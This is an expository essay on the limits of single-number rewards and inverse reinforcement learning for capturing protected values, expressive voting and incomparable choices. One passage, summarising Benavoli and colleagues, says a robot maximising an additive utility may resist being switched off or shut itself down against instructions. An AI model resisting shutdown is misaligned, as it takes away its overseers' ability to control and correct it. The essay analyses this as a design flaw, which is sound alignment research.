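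A more practical safeguard, which experimenters used with voters, is to add few features, give each the same weight in every case, and test the result on choices that were not used to fit it. Someone still has to decide which features to add. Schroeder gives an example from health economics, where cost-effectiveness studies can account for how benefits are distributed but usually do not. In one major discussion, an economist reviewed much evidence that most people care about distribution, then left distribution out because the evidence conflicted and the basis for the concern was contentious.

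The table below shows what is needed to model each motive. "Ordinary utility" means a utility function over results alone, including results for other people. Where the table lists weaker axioms, a modeller could often restore the standard ones by adding still more to the description of the outcome, but the model would then have less predictive power.

| Motive | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
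| Concern for results | A voter who wants the poor to have the money and will pay if others do | Ordinary utility |
| Expressing support | The $12 voter | Widened outcome: how she voted |
| A rule about one's own acts, with a finite price | Abe, with w at 3 | Widened outcome: who acts, and when |
| Manners or fairness in choosing | The guest who leaves the last apple | Widened outcome: what else was on offer |
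| Living up to a social category | The engineer who refuses the tobacco job | Widened outcome: his category and its prescriptions |
| Protecting a belief about oneself | The landowner who will not hear the offer | Widened outcome: what he will later infer from his choice |
| Acting for the right reason | The honest customer, as opposed to the gangster | Widened outcome: the motive, which one choice may not reveal |
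| Symbolic value that a small risk destroys | The engineer offered a 10% chance of cigarette work | Weaker axioms: no independence |
| Refusal at any price and any risk | A landowner who rejects a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the trees | Weaker axioms: no continuity |
| No settled view between unlike goods | A person who cannot rank literacy against longer life | Weaker axioms: no completeness |
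| Every option is wrong | A landowner who must destroy one of several protected forests | Weaker axioms: no transitivity, if the ranking is cyclic |

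## What a single reward number cannot represent

A reward function gives each outcome a single number, however much detail the modeller includes in describing that outcome. A single number can represent the engineer's objection to tobacco firms, because that objection has a price, but it cannot represent a landowner's refusal of every price and every risk, circular preferences, or the view that two options cannot be compared.

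### A loss that no gain can outweigh

Suppose the landowner's best outcome is to keep his forest and receive $1 million, the middle one is to keep it and receive nothing, and the worst is to lose it. His preferences violate continuity because no gamble between the best and worst outcomes is as good to him as the middle one. He prefers the gamble if it carries no risk to the forest, but he prefers the middle outcome if there is any risk at all.

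If all the utilities are finite, he will always accept a small enough risk of losing the forest in exchange for the extra million. For example, if keeping the forest is worth 0, the extra million 1, and losing the forest minus one billion, he takes the money whenever the risk is below about one in a billion. Giving the loss a utility of minus infinity avoids this, but then every gamble with some chance of losing the forest has an expected utility of minus infinity. A one-in-a-billion risk would be as bad to him as certain loss, and he would have no reason to fight a fire that he might fail to put out.

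Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that a list of utilities can represent a person's preferences if they satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, even if they violate continuity. The person compares options by their average on the first utility, and a later utility counts only when the averages on all earlier ones tie. Theorists call this lexicographic utility because dictionaries order words in the same way. If continuity also holds, one utility is enough, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates and extends Hausner's theorem.

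Hausner's theorem leaves the length of the list open. Shakerinava and colleagues add a condition, Safety First, under which two entries are enough. It says that one outcome is so bad that any gamble with some chance of it is worse than every gamble with none. Among the other outcomes, continuity holds as usual. Each safe outcome then gets the utilities (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility, and the terrible outcome gets (−1, 0). The average of the first entry is minus the probability of disaster. With u in millions of dollars, the landowner ranks these options from best to worst:

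| Option | Chance of losing the forest | Average utilities (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the forest, no payment | 0 | (0, 0) |
| $5 million and a tiny risk | 1 in a billion | (−0.000000001, 5) |
| $1 million and the same risk | 1 in a billion | (−0.000000001, 1) |
| $100 million and a larger risk | 1 in a million | (−0.000001, 100) |
| Sell the forest for felling | 1 | (−1, 0) |

He cares about money, since he prefers $5 million to $1 million when the risk of losing the forest is the same, but no sum makes up for a greater risk. Under the condition, all ways of losing the forest are also equally bad, so he would not care whether he got a good price for it.

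A landowner makes many decisions over the years, so a learner needs rewards that add up over time. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the conditions under which a single reward can represent preferences between policies, which are rules for how to act in each situation. These conditions are the four axioms plus a fifth, under which delaying any two futures by one step shrinks the difference between them by a fixed factor. Shakerinava and colleagues drop continuity and instead assume that past events do not change what a person prefers for the future. Each event then has a list of rewards. If there is a single terrible outcome, the list again has two entries, and this year's income is weighted by the chance that the forest survives the following years.

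### A fitted price for the forest

A learner that uses the Bradley-Terry model has no such list. Suppose it gives the landowner a reward of 0 for refusing an offer and x − K for accepting, where x is the value of the offer and K is a penalty for giving up the forest. He receives many offers worth 10 units and refuses 99% of them. The odds of refusal are 99 to 1, so K − 10 equals the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6, and K is about 14.6. The model then predicts a 50% chance that he accepts an offer of 14.6 and a 99.55% chance that he accepts one of 20, which is only twice the offer he almost always refused.

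Data on larger offers only partly help. Suppose he also refuses 99% of offers worth 20, and the learner sees equal numbers of each. No value of K fits a refusal rate that is the same at both prices. The best fit is about 23.9, which predicts 2% acceptance at 20 and roughly one in a million at 10. The model still predicts that he would sell at 30. The learner could fit both rates exactly by giving money no weight, but then it would predict that he does not care what price he gets for his wheat.

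If he refuses every offer, K has no best value. The same happens to the gap between two rewards when every rater picks the same response. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) gives the exact condition, which Lester Ford published in 1957. Bradley-Terry scores have finite best values only if, however the options are divided into two groups, some option in the first group has beaten one in the second. With every sale in the first group and keeping the forest in the second, the condition fails because no sale has beaten keeping the forest. Statisticians call this case complete separation. As *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains, the fitted probability of every choice he made is then 1.

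Developers use regularisation to keep scores from growing without limit. It adds a penalty for extreme values to the training objective, and the strength of that penalty then determines the price the model assigns to the landowner's land. Suppose he refuses 100 offers worth 10, and training minimises the usual logarithmic error, summed over the offers, plus cK²/2, where K is the model's score for keeping the land and c is the penalty strength the developer chooses. The same 100 refusals give a K of 14.2 when c is 0.1, 16.4 when c is 0.01, and 18.6 when c is 0.001.

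*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats scores that grow without limit as a common failure, and proposes a method that restrains the gap between two scores as the predicted probability nears 1. This makes sense for most comparisons, because a rater who preferred one paragraph five times out of five might well prefer the other on the sixth. But when someone would refuse an option at any price, an unlimited gap is correct. Sun and Shen find that estimated rewards can become unreliable when two options are far apart, and conclude that comparisons should pair options with similar rewards, but an option that violates a protected value is far from almost every other option.

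A large finite penalty can imitate an infinite one when the offers and risks are limited. If no offer is worth more than 100 and no risk is smaller than one in a million, a penalty above 100 million makes the landowner refuse every time. But without those limits, the landowner would take an offer that was large enough or carried a small enough risk. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

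### When the slightest risk decides everything

Lexicographic utility has the opposite fault. The landowner would have to oppose a road that let ambulances reach his village if it raised the chance of a forest fire by one in ten million. He would also have to stop driving to the forest, since a hot exhaust can set dry grass alight. Almost any two acts differ slightly in the risk they pose to the forest, so the first utility on his list settles nearly every choice, and the second, which covers everything else he cares about, hardly ever affects his decision.

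Few people give one value absolute priority over all others. Even people with protected values often accepted tiny risks to those values in Baron and Leshner's experiments. Shakerinava and colleagues say that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that people cannot trade off, and that such goals may be less common in practice.

A single number can represent the preferences of someone who refuses every price for something but accepts small risks of losing it. Suppose each extra dollar matters less to the landowner than the last, and no amount of money is worth more than 50 units to him. If the forest is worth 1,000 units, he would refuse any offer for it, yet for enough money he would accept an almost 5% risk of losing it. His preferences satisfy all four axioms. Refusing every price therefore does not violate continuity by itself, although refusing every risk, however small, does. A learner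 that assumes every dollar is worth the same cannot represent him, because some sum would then exceed 1,000 units.

Setting a limit on risk is another compromise, but it can require odd behaviour. Suppose the landowner will accept an average risk of one in a million. Leaving the land alone is worth 0 and carries no risk, while a road is worth 10 and carries a risk of two in a million. The best policy within the limit is to toss a coin to decide whether to build. Shakerinava and colleagues explain that such limits violate both independence and continuity, whereas strict priority violates only continuity. They prove that, under strict priority, some policy without coin tosses is best from every starting point. But their proof assumes that every entry in the list is discounted over time, so it does not cover the landowner's undiscounted probability of losing the forest.

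### Money that makes an offer worse

When Ginges and colleagues added money to a peace deal, absolutist settlers became angrier. A reward that adds up separate terms for money and land cannot reproduce this. If the term for money is positive, more money always improves an offer, and if it is negative, the reward wrongly predicts that the settlers would also turn down a pay rise.

Another term solves the problem:

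r = m − 10 × L − 1.5 × m × L

Here m is the amount of money, and L is 1 if the deal gives up sacred land and 0 if it does not. The last term, an interaction term, lets the value of money depend on whether the deal gives up sacred land. Each unit of money adds 1 to the reward for an ordinary deal and subtracts 0.5 from the reward for a deal that gives up sacred land.

| | No money | Four units of money |
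|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deal | 0 | 4 |
| Deal that gives up land | −10 | −12 |

All four rewards are finite, and the preferences they describe satisfy the four axioms. A single reward number can therefore represent the backfire much more easily than a refusal at any risk. The backfire rules out only rewards that treat money and land separately.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, find the same kind of reversal in the problem of switching off a robot. They use a theorem about additive utilities. Roughly, if a person's preference about one part of an outcome never depends on the other, her utility is a sum with a term for each part. But whether she wants a robot off depends on whether she has told it to shut down or to continue. An additive utility gives "off" the same value under either instruction,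 so a robot that maximises it may resist being switched off, or switch itself off against instructions. Benavoli and colleagues instead let the value of "off" depend on the instruction and give it lexicographic priority over the robot's task. They warn that this dependence, though simple to state, is hard to learn from preference data.

The settler's interaction term might also be hard to learn. A neural network that takes the whole offer as input can represent the term without a special formula, but a designer who lists features by hand has to include it, and 20 features form 190 possible pairs. Either way, the data must show the effect. Suppose refusing has a reward of 0. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that the settler accepts the unpaid land deal about once in 22,000 offers and the paid one about once in 163,000. In any realistic dataset he refuses both every time, so the data show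 no difference between them. If he compared the two deals directly, the model predicts, with the same rewards, that he would choose the unpaid one 88% of the time.

### Preferences that run in a circle

A reward function also implies that preferences are transitive. Suppose the engineer asks a language model about the tobacco job, and it writes three responses. A asks about his conscience, B compares the salaries, and C suggests that he talk to his family. The raters fall into three groups of equal size:

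| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. No reward function can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, when the actual split is two to one.

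Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair of responses ties, a reward function can match the majority's preference on every pair unless those preferences contain a cycle. Without a cycle, we can start with any response and keep moving to one that a majority prefers to it. We never return to an earlier response, so we must end at one that beats all the others. We give that response the highest reward, then repeat the process with the rest to assign the lower rewards.

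This standard is easier to meet than the Bradley-Terry model's because it concerns only the order of the rewards. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry model implies that 69% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 60% or 90%, the model fits badly even though the preferences form no cycle.

Liu and colleagues simulated random divisions of opinion over three responses and found cycles in about 6% of cases. They also prove that, with at least three raters, the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes that raters draw their rankings at random, though it allows some responses to be more popular than others. Real raters may agree much more than that. A single cycle among hundreds of responses also counts, so a high chance of a cycle does not mean that a reward model gets many comparisons wrong.

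Liu and colleagues assume that each rater has a consistent ranking, so the cycles in their theorem appear only when raters' preferences are combined. But one person can also have cyclic preferences. A landowner who must destroy one of three forests, and thinks every choice wrong, might rank each option below one of the others, as Peterson suggested. A reward model fitted to his choices would give the three options equal scores, just as it would for someone who did not care which forest was destroyed.

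An apparent cycle in one person's preferences may also come from several consistent rankings. The engineer might think about his conscience on Monday, his salary on Tuesday and his family on Wednesday, and rank the three responses differently each day. A learner that pooled his choices could not distinguish him from three different people. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) investigates whether several rankings could explain the cycles that can form in language models' pooled answers to repeated comparisons.

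### Models without a single score

General preference models can represent cycles because they score pairs of responses instead of single ones. The model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each response a vector, or list of numbers, and calculates each pair's score from the two vectors. In the simplest version, responses are points on a circle:

log-odds that A beats B = k × sin(angle of A − angle of B)

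If A is at 240°, B at 120° and C at 0°, each response is 120° ahead of the one it beats. C is ahead of A because 0° is the same position as 360°. Setting k to 0.8 gives odds of two to one for every pair, as in the three groups of raters. With twice as many dimensions as there are responses, vectors of this kind can reproduce any set of pairwise scores.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out a weakness. On the circle, a response beats only those less than 180° behind it. A, B and C are spread too widely for a fourth response to beat all of them, even if every rater prefers it. Extra dimensions solve this case, but for any fixed number of dimensions there is some cycle that leaves no room for a response that beats everything in it. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary reward to the cyclic score:

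log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic score of A against B

On artificial data with built-in cycles, this model learned both the overall winner and the cycle. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can identify the best of four responses, it did only slightly better than Bradley-Terry. Accuracy was 57.6% compared with 55.9% with a small Gemma model, and 71.0% compared with 70.1% with a larger Llama model. The benchmark mostly covers topics such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety, where some answers really are better than others, so the results are weak evidence about how much cycles matter when people disagree about values.

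Without a single score, training needs something else to maximise. Google DeepMind's Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half the time. In the three-group example, the solution is to give each response a third of the time. But if one response beats every other, the method gives only that one, unless a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the winner beats its rivals with 53%, 52% and 51% of raters, so dropping the single score can still leave a large minority without its preferred answer.

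Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, think Nash learning may be too pessimistic because it optimizes against the strongest possible opponent. Their alternative starts with one response, repeatedly moves towards responses people prefer to the current one, and uses the long-run frequencies of the responses. When differences in reward explain every comparison, both methods give the same answer as ordinary reward-based training. When the cyclic part of preferences is small, the two methods still nearly agree and stay close to a reward-based solution. So the loss from using a single reward depends on how strong the cycles are.

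### Options that cannot be compared

The usual comparison allows two answers, that the first option is better or that the second is. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) adds two more, "indifferent" and "incomparable", and shows that the Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which neither of these occurs.

A single reward number can represent indifference between two options, but not incomparability. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his mother. Suppose he prefers neither option. If they were equally good to him, the chance to contribute slightly more to the war would make him prefer joining. If he still has no preference after that improvement, the options were incomparable.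 A reward function can represent his lack of preference only by giving both options the same number, and any improvement to one would then make its number larger.

Wang argues that choices alone don't show whether someone already had a preference. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon. She may also find the cities incomparable and pick one arbitrarily, or have had no preference until she thought it over and formed one. The learner receives the same data in each case. Asking her repeatedly may not help, since an even split between the cities could also mean that she likes them equally or is unsure.

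Benavoli and colleagues model a rater who has to choose anyway, and who does so by combining two utilities with weights that vary a little from one occasion to the next. Suppose fighting scores 10 for the student's country and 0 for his mother, while staying scores 0 for his country and 10 for his mother. If the weight on his country averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05, he chooses each option half the time. If fighting instead scored 10.2 for his country, he would always choose this improved version over the original, but he would choose it over staying only 54% of the time.

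No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three results. Fighting and staying must have equal scores, and the improved version of fighting must have a far higher score than the original. The model therefore predicts that the student will almost always choose the improved version over staying, but he doesn't. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality treats this mismatch as error, even though the student considered both of his values every time.

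The example also suggests that choices reveal more than Wang allows, because three well-chosen comparisons show a pattern that no single score explains. But to show this pattern, a dataset would have to include slightly improved copies of its options, and the pattern could also come from uncertainty about which option is better.

Keeping the two utilities separate does not identify hard choices either. An algorithm can use Pareto optimisation to list every option that no other option beats in every respect. Wang's counterexample is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better than the other in some respect, so both stay on the list, although nobody would find the choice hard.

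## Inferring expressive and identity motives from behaviour

A reward function with one extra term can represent the engineer's refusals, and a list of two utilities can represent the preferences of a landowner who accepts no risk at all. But a learner that can represent both motives still has to work out who has them. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer this from behaviour, but both the reward function and the planner that turns it into behaviour are unknown.

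Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a learner cannot separate what a person wants from how well she chooses from behaviour alone. Researchers already knew that many reward functions can explain the same choices, but they usually assumed that the person chooses well, in which case observing her in more situations helps. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without this assumption, even a complete and correct record of what she would do in every situation, which no real learner could have, is not enough to infer what she wants.

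### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. A learner can therefore fit the engineer's rejection of tobacco firms by modelling him as wanting to promote smoking but being very bad at acting on that preference.

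Armstrong and Mindermann describe three extreme pairs of planner and reward function, which they call degenerate. All three fit everything the engineer does.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about him |
|---|---|---|
| Does what he does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | He wants nothing |
| Takes the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does in each situation, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does |
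| Takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does in each situation, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does and always picks the worst |

The second pair pays him for doing exactly what he does. In symbols, if π(s) is his act in situation s, then

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

This redescribes his behaviour without any limit, setting the expressive value E to 1 for every act he performs and giving the results no value. On this reading he is perfectly rational and all his acts are expressive, including brushing his teeth. The reward function is also useless to a machine meant to help him, because the machine can score well only by copying him.

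A learner that does not know which pair is right cannot avoid the risk of a large loss by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the learner does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible. The learner cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function fits the behaviour.

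### Why simplicity does not help

The obvious reply is that a learner should prefer simple explanations, and that an engineer who longs to promote smoking but always fails is a contrived one. Armstrong and Mindermann test this reply by measuring the complexity of a planner and reward function pair as the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour also generates it, because a program can apply the planner to the reward function. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
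2. A programmer who has the behaviour can build each degenerate pair from it with a few more instructions. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. A realistic pair has to contain more than the behaviour, because it also records how far each bias distorts each choice. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic pair would have to specify the size of this effect, and why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine.

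A learner that prefers simplicity will therefore tend to prefer the degenerate pairs. The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. The first two depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the realistic pair had the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no reasonable language would be like that, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

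Some critics have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would rule out all three degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could then use the first pair in some situations and the second in the rest.

Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't settle whether a person wants something or wants its opposite. If a planner and a reward function together fit the person's behaviour, so do the negative of that reward function and a planner that pursues the negative of whatever reward function it receives. The second pair adds only two minus signs, so it is almost exactly as simple. The explanation that an engineer hates tobacco and acts accordingly is therefore barely simpler than the explanation that he loves tobacco and always acts against his own wishes.

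*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) also appeals to simplicity, but to support the theory that people follow norms learned from their society, including the norm of behaving rationally. It argues that this theory can reproduce all the behaviour that reward-based theories explain, with fewer assumptions. But an engineer who follows the norm "people like me don't do that" and one who gets a reward for living up to it turn down the same jobs. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, counting assumptions is a poor way to choose between these two explanations. The theory's other claim, that it explains a wider range of social behaviour, is a better argument because evidence could count against it.

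### What a normative assumption adds

To choose among the pairs, a learner needs a belief about the planner or the reward function that it cannot get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, because it includes a view about what counts as roughly rational. One example is the assumption that people seldom act against their own interests for years on end. People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions. Two learners with different assumptions could watch the same person forever and still disagree about what she wants, even if neither made a calculation error.

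In many uses the assumption is harmless. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Few people would dispute that drivers are trying, imperfectly, to have a quick and pleasant trip. People agree much less about what someone is trying to do when she votes or refuses a sale.

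*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how people act from tasks in which their rewards are already known, because a learner cannot infer both the planner and the reward function from behaviour alone. For example, a researcher could pay the engineer for points in a game, learn what mistakes he tends to make, and use the same planner to interpret his career. This works if he chooses jobs the way he plays games. But a game played for points gives him little chance to act on principle, so the learner may come to treat any choice that loses money as an error. The researcher also has to assume that he is playing for the points.

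### The $600 million vote

Suppose a citizen gives up $10 worth of time to vote for a policy that would cost her $1,000. Let p be the chance that her vote decides the result, W the policy's total value to her after she has paid the $1,000, and E the satisfaction she gets from voting for it. If she votes only when it is worth her time, then

E + p × W ≥ 10

Let p be 1 in 60 million, the average for the 2008 presidential election. A learner that allows only outcome motives sets E to zero, so it must infer that the policy is worth at least $600 million to her. Allowing for noise does not help much. If she votes for such policies in nine elections out of ten, and the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 per dollar, it infers a value of about $732 million.

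This is less absurd than it sounds if she cares about other people as much as herself, because $600 million is only $2 for each of 300 million Americans. But someone that altruistic would pay the $1,000 if the choice were hers alone, and would keep paying until she ran out of money.

If the model includes an expressive term, the vote is also consistent with a W of −$1,000 and an E slightly above $10, or equally well with a W of $300 million and an E of $5. The vote rules out some combinations of W and E but leaves infinitely many, and another vote under the same conditions doesn't narrow them further.

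The learner needs to see her choose when her vote decides the outcome. Suppose she is offered that choice, at the same $10 cost in time, and lets the policy fail. Then E + W < 10. Together with the first inequality, this implies that W is less than p × W, which is possible only if W is negative. The policy would leave her worse off, so E must be more than $10. The learner could not have inferred this from ordinary ballots alone, however many it observed. If she passes the policy instead, the learner finds out less, because she might want the result or might have an E of more than $1,000.

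The first estimate contains no sign that it is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a learner with the wrong model of behaviour still arrives at a well-defined reward function, which may not be the person's own. With the same model, data from more elections could make the $732 million estimate more precise without correcting it.

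The conclusion about E also depends on her beliefs. If she thinks her vote has a 2% chance of deciding the result, a W of only $500 explains her first choice without any expressive motive. Rawat and Rust treat this as a general problem. They survey attempts to infer both preferences and beliefs from the same choices, which economists can do only by adding restrictions.

A learner with the right model still needs data from the relevant situations. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still finding out how to get what they want. If the learner assumes only that a person's average regret becomes negligible over time, it can recover her favourite action in each situation but not how she ranks the others. Assuming Boltzmann rationality lets it bound the error in the inferred rewards, but the bound depends on how often she encounters each situation. A voter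 in a national election rarely casts the deciding vote, so her behaviour provides little data about what she would do in that situation.

### A refusal with several explanations

A landowner has turned down every offer below $5 million for his forest. The table gives three accounts of him, and each predicts that he will sell for any offer above that.

| Account | Reward function | Planner | Most he would pay to save the forest from a fire |
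|---|---|---|---|
| Value | The forest is worth $5 million to him | No bias | $5 million |
| Rule | The forest is worth $500,000, and selling it for felling costs him a further $4.5 million | No bias | $500,000 |
| Bias | The forest is worth $500,000 | Counts the loss of a forest ten times over if he causes it | $500,000 |

A fire would distinguish the first account from the other two. A smaller forest might then distinguish the rule from the bias. If the forest were half the size, and so worth half as much, the biased landowner would sell for $2.5 million, while a fixed penalty for selling would keep the rule-follower's price at $4.75 million. But the rule's penalty could instead be proportional to the number of trees. It would then be $2.25 million for the smaller forest, so the rule-follower would also sell for $2.5 million, and the rule and the bias would lead to the same choices in every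 case.

The two explanations differ only in whether the extra weight belongs to the reward function or to the planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that we cannot tell which from behaviour. The difference matters because he was right to turn down $1 million if he has a rule, but made a mistake that cost him $500,000 if he has a bias.

He may also have refused without considering any offer. Suppose he throws the company's letters away unopened, and one of them contains an offer of $20 million. A learner that assumes he read it will infer that the forest is worth more than $20 million to him. Freedman, Shah and Dragan analyse this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2020). Their example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one he notices. A robot that assumes he also saw the cheaper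 packet, which contains more peanuts, infers that he likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

In simulations on small grids, Freedman and colleagues gave the learner various wrong assumptions about which options the person had considered. These typically made no difference to how well the learner then acted. The results were worst when the person and the learner each had options the other lacked, and only the learner knew about the best option of all. The person's choice could then be the worst one on the learner's list, and the learner moved strongly towards the opposite of the true reward function. A learner is likely to make this mistake with a landowner who finds it shameful even to think about a price, since the better the offers he ignores, the more the forest seems to be worth.

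Occasional acceptances are also ambiguous. Computer scientists usually interpret the randomness in Boltzmann rationality as error. Rawat and Rust show that economists derive the same formula by assuming that a person always picks the best option but has reasons the observer cannot see. When the engineer accepts one tobacco job in ten, the acceptance may be a lapse, or the job may have had an advantage missing from the data. A rational person choosing between options she cannot compare also seems to make random errors, though Benavoli and colleagues show that her apparent error rate varies with the pair of options.

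### How wrong the model can be

No learner will have a perfect model of how people choose, so it matters how much error it can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023) answered this for the standard models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One of their theorems concerns a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality and has unlimited data. Such a learner is guaranteed to find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one if and only if, in every situation, the person takes the best actions more often than any others.

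The theorem holds even when a person makes frequent mistakes, as long as each particular mistake is less common than the best choice. An engineer with three options, who chooses the best one 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time, meets this condition, whatever the reason for his mistakes. The condition fails for a landowner whose bias makes him refuse a good offer nine times in ten, and a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that he wants to refuse. The biases that matter here are therefore those that push a person towards the same mistake repeatedly.

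The guarantee covers only the best policies. If the learner must also rank all the others correctly, it can tolerate errors only in β. A learner that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then examined how large the resulting errors can be. They found that very different reward functions can produce almost identical behaviour under Boltzmann rationality and any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function. Voting is an extreme case. Suppose two people each spend $10 of time on voting yes and get $10 of satisfaction from it, but one would gain $1,000 if the policy passed and the other would lose $1,000. With p at 1 in 60 million and β at 1 per dollar, the first votes yes 50.0004% of the time and the second 49.9996%. It would take tens of billions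 of elections to tell them apart by their ballots, and a tiny flaw in the model or the records could reverse the conclusion about which of them benefits from the policy.

Small mistakes about the person's circumstances can be just as harmful. The standard models require assumptions about how likely each act is to lead to each result and how heavily the person discounts the future. Skalse and Abate prove that if either assumption is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function can be nearly unrelated to the true one. A misjudged pivot probability is a mistake about how likely an act is to lead to a result. A mistake about discounting could distort what is inferred about the engineer, if he refuses tobacco jobs for the sake of what he will think of himself in 20 years.

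These worst-case results show that some reward functions will be badly misread. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a learner that could rule those out in advance might do much better. Their theorems still give reason to doubt that a nearly correct model of people will always lead to nearly correct inferences about their motives.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, even with a correct model, a reward function learned under one set of probabilities may recommend the wrong acts under another. In the example of the $600 million vote, one reward function gives the voter $10 for voting yes, whatever happens. Another gives her $600 million if her vote decides the result and nothing otherwise. Both average $10 per vote in a national election, so they predict the same behaviour there. On a committee where her vote decided one case in ten, voting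 yes would be worth $10 to her under the first function and $60 million under the second.

### When irrationality helps

Biases do not always make people's preferences harder to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as optimism, short-sightedness and random error, and measured how well a learner could infer their reward functions. They used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so they could not have checked the learner's inferences against it.

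When the learner had an exact model of the person's bias, seven of the eight kinds of bias made inference better, at some strengths, than it was with a perfectly rational person. The exception was a distorted response to gains and losses. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned far ahead merged in the same way under all of them, so his behaviour gave the learner almost no information about which one he had. A short-sighted driver went off the road to overtake if he cared enough about speed, and his behaviour gave the learner about half the information it needed to identify his reward function.

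The landowner who refused 99% of offers worth 10 units illustrates the same effect. His rare acceptances let the learner estimate his price at about 14.6 units. If he had been perfectly consistent and refused every offer, the learner could have inferred only that his price was above 10.

This kind of inference depends on knowing the bias. When the simulated people had systematic biases but the learner assumed Boltzmann rationality, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Fixing β at 10 may explain some of these errors, since later work found that the Boltzmann model can handle many biases when β is fitted well. Chan and colleagues also found that a learner often did better than the Boltzmann model if it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. In the landowner's case, a rough estimate of how much people overcount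 the harm they cause might therefore be enough, but the learner would first have to know that the extra weight was a bias and not a rule.

### What would tell the motives apart

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of one act that could have either of two opposite motives. Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand, which loses only if he holds the last two tens. She may think she is ahead and want his money. Or she may be attracted to him, judge from his confidence that he has the tens, and want to flatter him by letting him win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand. Her reasoning would show which is right, since she works out the odds from the cards in one case and reads Bob's manner in the other. Watching her play when she knew what he held would also help, though Armstrong and Mindermann note that drawing a conclusion from that already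 requires many normative assumptions.

**Varied stakes.** An observer can vary an act's consequences while keeping what it expresses the same. The voter who supports a policy when p is tiny and rejects it when p is 1 shows that she does not want it to pass. The landowner's response to the fire is similar evidence, because the fire threatens the forest without requiring him to sell it. The stakes also have to be large enough to matter. The voting experiments gave mixed evidence on whether people vote differently when their votes matter more, but the stakes in some of them were tiny.

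The test assumes that the expressive value stays fixed while the stakes change, but a yes vote may express more when the voter is solely responsible for the result. Changing the stakes also cannot distinguish a rule from a bias that gives the same weight to the same acts, and it could mislead a learner about which choice to trust. A voter who stops voting to help the poor when her vote is decisive may be revealing her true priorities, or she may be giving in to a temptation she does not face when her vote is unlikely to matter.

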